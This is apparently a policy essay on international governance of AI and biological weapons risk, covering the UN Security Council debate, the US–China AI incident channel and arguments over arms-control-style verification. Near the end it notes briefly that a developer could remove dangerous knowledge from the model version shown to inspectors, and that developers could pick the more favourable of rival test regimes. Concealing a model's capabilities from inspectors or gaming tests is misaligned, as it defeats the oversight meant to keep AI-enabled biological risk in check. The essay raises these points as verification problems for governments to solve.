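A new agreement that only banned using AI to develop biological weapons would add little, because the BWC already forbids states to develop them by any method. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires every country to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from making them. An agreement would be more useful if it set out what governments must require of AI developers, such as testing for biological risk before release and reporting serious misuse. The council could make these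 requirements binding on all UN members, as it did with Resolution 1540, but any of its five permanent members could veto them.

The United States clearly opposed a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI with "new global governance structures" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted each state to decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, in Chinese). With two permanent members taking that view, the Security Council is very unlikely to create a regulator.

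China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking a monopoly and urged countries to promote open-source AI. Promoting open models conflicts with emergency response when an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, because it can't be recalled. Still, open models appeal to poorer countries. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before a July UN meeting on AI, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Any proposal to restrict open models would probably have to offer these governments something in return, such as training and equipment for testing.

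China is also building an alternative institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. By August, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. If that organisation and the Western testing centres adopted different biological tests, a developer could choose the more favourable result.

British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband took a position between a global regulator and purely national control. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that the leading companies had committed to let governments see what they are doing and that both sides should follow through. Britain plans to work towards a single set of global standards and to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, although the G20 cannot bind companies. Britain's AI Security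 Institute gives it some technical credibility.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington the next day. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The reported terms do not mention biological or nuclear misuse, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative had urged the two presidents that day to start work on AI and biological weapons. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

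The channel's value for biosecurity depends on what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the two governments had discussed covering incidents serious enough to affect national security. An American developer might find that scientists at a Chinese institute are using its model for worrying work on a virus. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone in its five cases intended to make a weapon, so an American official might not know whether the virus work was serious enough to report. The official might also hesitate to show Beijing what the company can see. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident. That would help officials decide what to report, but it would not address their reluctance to reveal what companies can see.

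In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This could include methods for biological tests without breaking any secrecy law. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen later that month, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The two leaders also met Russia's Vladimir Putin, and the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

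Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The reported agreement concerns how armies use AI, not whether a chatbot could help someone else build a weapon.

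### Whether arms control is the right model

Supporters of arms control for AI can point to the NPT's record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and more than 60 years later there are nine. American alliances and the cost of a weapons programme are part of the reason, but the treaty gave governments a way to show their neighbours that they weren't building a bomb. The United States and China also share an interest in stopping terrorists from releasing a virus that could spread to both countries.

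Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison because arms control counts and limits weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief or help design a protein, and an inspector would see no difference in the model. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They also argue that because China is behind, it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone down.

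The Soviet Union's record on biological weapons supports Dodge and Hochberg's fear of cheating. It signed the BWC in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for about two decades. But the United States gave up little by joining the treaty, because President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. A limit on AI development would put American companies at a far greater disadvantage if China ignored it, so Dodge and Hochberg's argument is much stronger against such limits than against a ban on biological misuse.

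International cooperation can also spread the technology it was meant to control. Under Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States and others shared civilian nuclear technology and training, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes. This is a good reason to keep weapons questions out of international AI tests.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent, rather than seek agreements. They cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years, in a section they say Claude largely wrote. But they concede that enforcement is weak, and mention Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Their plan is mainly a way to win a contest between states, and even perfect enforcement would not withdraw the Chinese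 models people have already downloaded or stop a terrorist group from using one.

Daley is more sympathetic to agreements but explains why they are so hard to verify, considering a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. The monitors would also have to establish that there were no undeclared runs. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centres and hides a run in one of them. Inspectors who visit 50 at random have a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to visit 950 for a 95% chance. Electricity use and chip purchases would narrow the search, but a rival could still learn from each visit how a company trains its models or which sites do military work.

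The inspected country therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and politicians on the other side use the doubt to demand more access. Better monitoring technology may not help, because it also lets a rival infer more from the same data. Governments have to choose how much doubt to accept. In 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a scientific calculation.

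Verifying that a country has no AI model able to help with a biological weapon would be harder still. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, but a biological design model can be small enough to train without attracting attention. A developer could also remove the dangerous knowledge from the version of its model that it gives inspectors.

Exchanging warnings or test methods avoids much of this difficulty, because neither country has to slow down or prove that it has no secret model. A true warning is useful even if the sender is hiding other things. The receiving country would still have to consider whether the warning was false, for example if it was meant to discredit a rival's product, but it could check a warning about an open-weight model with its own tests.

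Governments can start developing and testing methods before they have a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades doing this, and diplomats later built its methods into the verification system of the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI changes far too quickly for a two-decade process, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin with each country running the same exercise separately.
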